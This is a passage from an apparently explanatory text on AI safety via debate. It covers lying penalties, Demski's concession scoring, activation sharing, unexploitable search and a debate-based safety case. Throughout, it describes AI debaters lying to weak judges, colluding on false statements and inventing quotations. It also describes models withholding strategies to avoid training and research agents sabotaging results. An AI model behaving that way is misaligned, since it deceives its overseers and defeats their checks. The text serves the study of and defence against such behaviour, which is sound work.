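Large penalties do harm when the judge is wrong. If the judge also penalises honest debaters in 5% of debates, the minimum penalty rises from 1.5 to 2 at a catch rate of 20%, and from 4 to 8 at a catch rate of 10%. If honest debaters are as likely as liars to be penalised, no penalty works. A judge will also seldom know whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake, and punishing both gives debaters a reason to avoid hard questions. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater that admits ignorance, but only if it can successfully argue that its ignorance is justified, because otherwise it could plead ignorance every time.

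The game stays zero-sum if the opponent receives whatever the liar loses. This rewards careful checking, but it also rewards false accusations, and Bob invented quotations in front of the weakened judge even without this incentive. If nobody receives the penalty, each exposed lie lowers the debaters' combined reward, and they would both be better off overlooking each other's lies.

### Making it cheap to concede

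A debater who is losing while arguing honestly has little to lose by lying, so another approach is to let it concede with little penalty. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposes that the judge score every turn separately. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive objection to the previous statement and nothing for conceding or for saying something unconvincing. The debater whose statement was apparently refuted loses 2 points.

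Suppose one AI system advises a user to spend a found $100 bill on a kitten, and the other objects that the user may soon move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. If the judge finds this objection decisive, the first system loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first can then answer the objection, perhaps by pointing out that a friend would take the kitten, or concede and lose no more points. Because the points accumulate, a debater that lied in one turn has no reason to defend the lie in the next.

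The penalty is 2 points instead of 1 because the debate may end before the opponent can reply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it ends after any given turn. A debater with no honest reply left could tell a convincing lie, gain 1 point, and face a refutation 90% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the lie would earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, which is better than conceding. With a penalty of 2, it would average 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points.

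This calculation assumes that the opponent always refutes the lie. If it does so only with probability r, the average is 1 − 1.8r, so lying is again the better choice when r is below 56%. A penalty of 10 would lower this threshold to 11%, but it would also discourage opponents from objecting to lies. An opponent that exposes a lie would receive the same penalty if a dishonest reply then convinced the judge, so it would do better to keep quiet if the chance of such a reply exceeded 11%.

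These scores don't sum to zero, since each successful objection lowers the debaters' combined score by 1 point. Irving and colleagues warn against leaving zero-sum play. If both debaters were rewarded for seeming honest, they could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but false, because nobody has a definition of honesty to check them against. Kovařík, whose argument Demski quotes, gives the example of a debater that notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing out the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point it out if confusing the judge leads to a draw, but stay silent if it makes both debaters lose.

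Honest play is an equilibrium under Demski's rules if debates usually continue for long enough, but it isn't the only one. If debaters can find a convincing false reply to any argument, an opponent may prefer to concede to a lie to avoid losing more points. Even in the honest equilibrium, the second debater concedes as soon as it can, so it gets little practice in exposing lies, which could restart the cycle of forgetting. After a discussion with a commenter, Demski acknowledged that the post gives little argument for preferring scores that aren't zero-sum. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues tried the simpler change of allowing draws, but it did no better than training Alice without an opponent.

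### Letting debaters see each other's activations

Irving and colleagues also suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. The debaters would then resemble a single model playing against itself with full knowledge of both sides. The researchers expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

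The catch rate is the chance of discovering a lie multiplied by the chance of convincing the judge of it. Suppose an opponent convinces the judge of 80% of the lies it discovers. If access to activations raised discovery from 40% to 95%, the catch rate would rise from 32% to 76%, well above the 44% at which lying stops being advantageous in an even contest. If the judge accepted only 40% of correct objections, even perfect discovery would leave the catch rate at 40%, and lying would still be advantageous.

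Irving and colleagues would treat the activations as fixed inputs during training, so that Alice couldn't directly learn to adjust her thoughts to manipulate Bob's. But reinforcement learning could still favor internal patterns that happen to accompany successful lies, and over time Alice might come to lie without recognisable signs.

Access in both directions also helps the liar. Alice could see from Bob's activations whether he had noticed her last false statement, and lie more if he had not. This would undo any attempt to hide an opponent's skill. Giving only the critic access would avoid this, but the two sides would then debate under different rules.

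The idea is still an untested proposal from the 2018 paper. Kenton and colleagues hid each debater's private reasoning from its opponent during training. Seeing that reasoning might help an opponent, because an Alice instructed to give wrong answers sometimes wrote openly that she was supposed to be wrong. Demski imagines using such transparency to penalise dishonest thinking directly, which is possible only in a game that doesn't require one side to lie.

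### Unexploitable search

The remedies so far target lies that win debates, but a debater with several equally good answers may also pick the one that serves another aim. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) proposes a separate game to prevent this. In its example, an AI system gives sound advice on which experiments to run but consistently fails to mention problems the researchers have overlooked.

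The game works as follows:

1. Bob chooses a rule that labels some outputs as bad, and hides it from Alice.
2. Alice produces an output for the task.
3. If Bob's rule doesn't label the output as bad, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an output that scores about as well on the task and that his rule doesn't label as bad. Otherwise Alice wins.

Suppose four research plans are equally good by every visible measure, and one secretly helps Alice. If she always picks it, Bob can choose a rule against that plan, offer one of the others and win every time. If she picks each plan a quarter of the time, no rule against a single plan wins more than a quarter of the time. She has to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, so she can't consistently steer the result toward her own aim.

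Pfau and Irving assume that every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar visible score. At the equilibrium for players with unlimited computation, Alice chooses evenly among all high-scoring outputs, so at least half of her outputs are good. They call this a weak goal. For practical use, they suggest that Bob choose his rules from a small set defined by short prompts. Alice would then have to vary the properties that such prompts can describe, rather than trivial details such as variable names in a program.

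A commenter objects that Bob's rules could also label harmless outputs as bad, which would sometimes push a well-behaved Alice into doing harm. The post's defenders reply that harmless solutions usually far outnumber harmful ones, so a random choice would rarely be harmful. The commenter prefers penalising outputs that a human would be unlikely to produce, though that would need many human examples and could limit a system to human ability. The post also warns that Alice and Bob might share a hidden aim and collude by avoiding certain outputs.

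The post includes no direct experimental comparison for either approach, but the discussion describes a possible test of the game. Researchers would first train a model to write code with security flaws, then train it on the game and measure how quickly the rate of flaws returns to normal.

Unexploitable search doesn't remove the reason to lie to a weak opponent, because it treats the visible score as fixed. If a lie wins 80% of debates and honesty wins 50%, the honest answer scores too low for Bob to use it to challenge the lie. Alice might have to randomise among several profitable lies. The method therefore depends on other remedies first making honesty at least as rewarding as lying.

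### What a safety case requires of training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The sketch covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The agent works on each task for about 12 hours in an offline data centre, returns something like a research paper, and starts afresh on the next task.

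The sketch first requires training to converge to an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise call a protocol successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. An approximate global equilibrium rules out weak opponents by definition, so the remaining difficulty is showing that training has reached one.

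Small or shrinking improvements show at most that training has reached a local equilibrium, where minor changes no longer help. An opponent that never questions a certain kind of claim is never rewarded for questioning it, so it may never learn to. The debater can then keep making false claims of that kind while both sides appear to have finished learning. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that ordinary training would find the global equilibrium. Computers can solve similar leader-and-follower games quickly when someone can list all the strategies, but nobody can do that for debate.

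The sketch also requires guarantees about exploration. A capable model might deliberately avoid trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it, for example by withholding counterarguments it doesn't want humans to know. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence she wasn't holding back better strategies. The same test could reveal lies that Bob had been missing, since her reward should drop once he learns to expose them. But if Bob avoids the same arguments as Alice, he may never find them. Other suggestions include estimating what a trusted model could achieve with many attempts and looking for signs of avoidance inside the model. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees about exploration.

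Finally, training has to continue after deployment. Debate would evaluate every answer and action, and the developers would update the model at regular intervals under the same rewards as before. The finished paper would go through several more debates, and the company would use it only if it passed all of them. If a false paper had a 50% chance of passing each debate independently, about one in a thousand false papers would pass ten debates. A true paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. But the debates may not be independent, because an opponent that can't recognise a certain kind of lie may miss it in all ten.

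Continued training is meant to keep the error rate low enough that a few errors can't cause a disaster. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, errs in 0.1% of them, and needs ten bad actions to sabotage a project. If errors occurred independently, ten or more would occur in the same run about once in ten million runs. But the same average rate allows ten bad actions in one run and none in the next nine. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about each error and want a limit on the errors within a single run. An average over many runs wouldn't provide that limit if the agent lied only when it recognised a weak opponent.

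Debates during deployment could also restart the cycle of forgetting, because an agent that is honest for months gives its opponent few lies to catch. Developers could insert false claims into some debates to keep the opponent in practice. In the example with costly checking, they would need to do this in more than one in 36 debates. The opponent would then stay alert to the kinds of lies the developers had thought of, but the agent might still find others.
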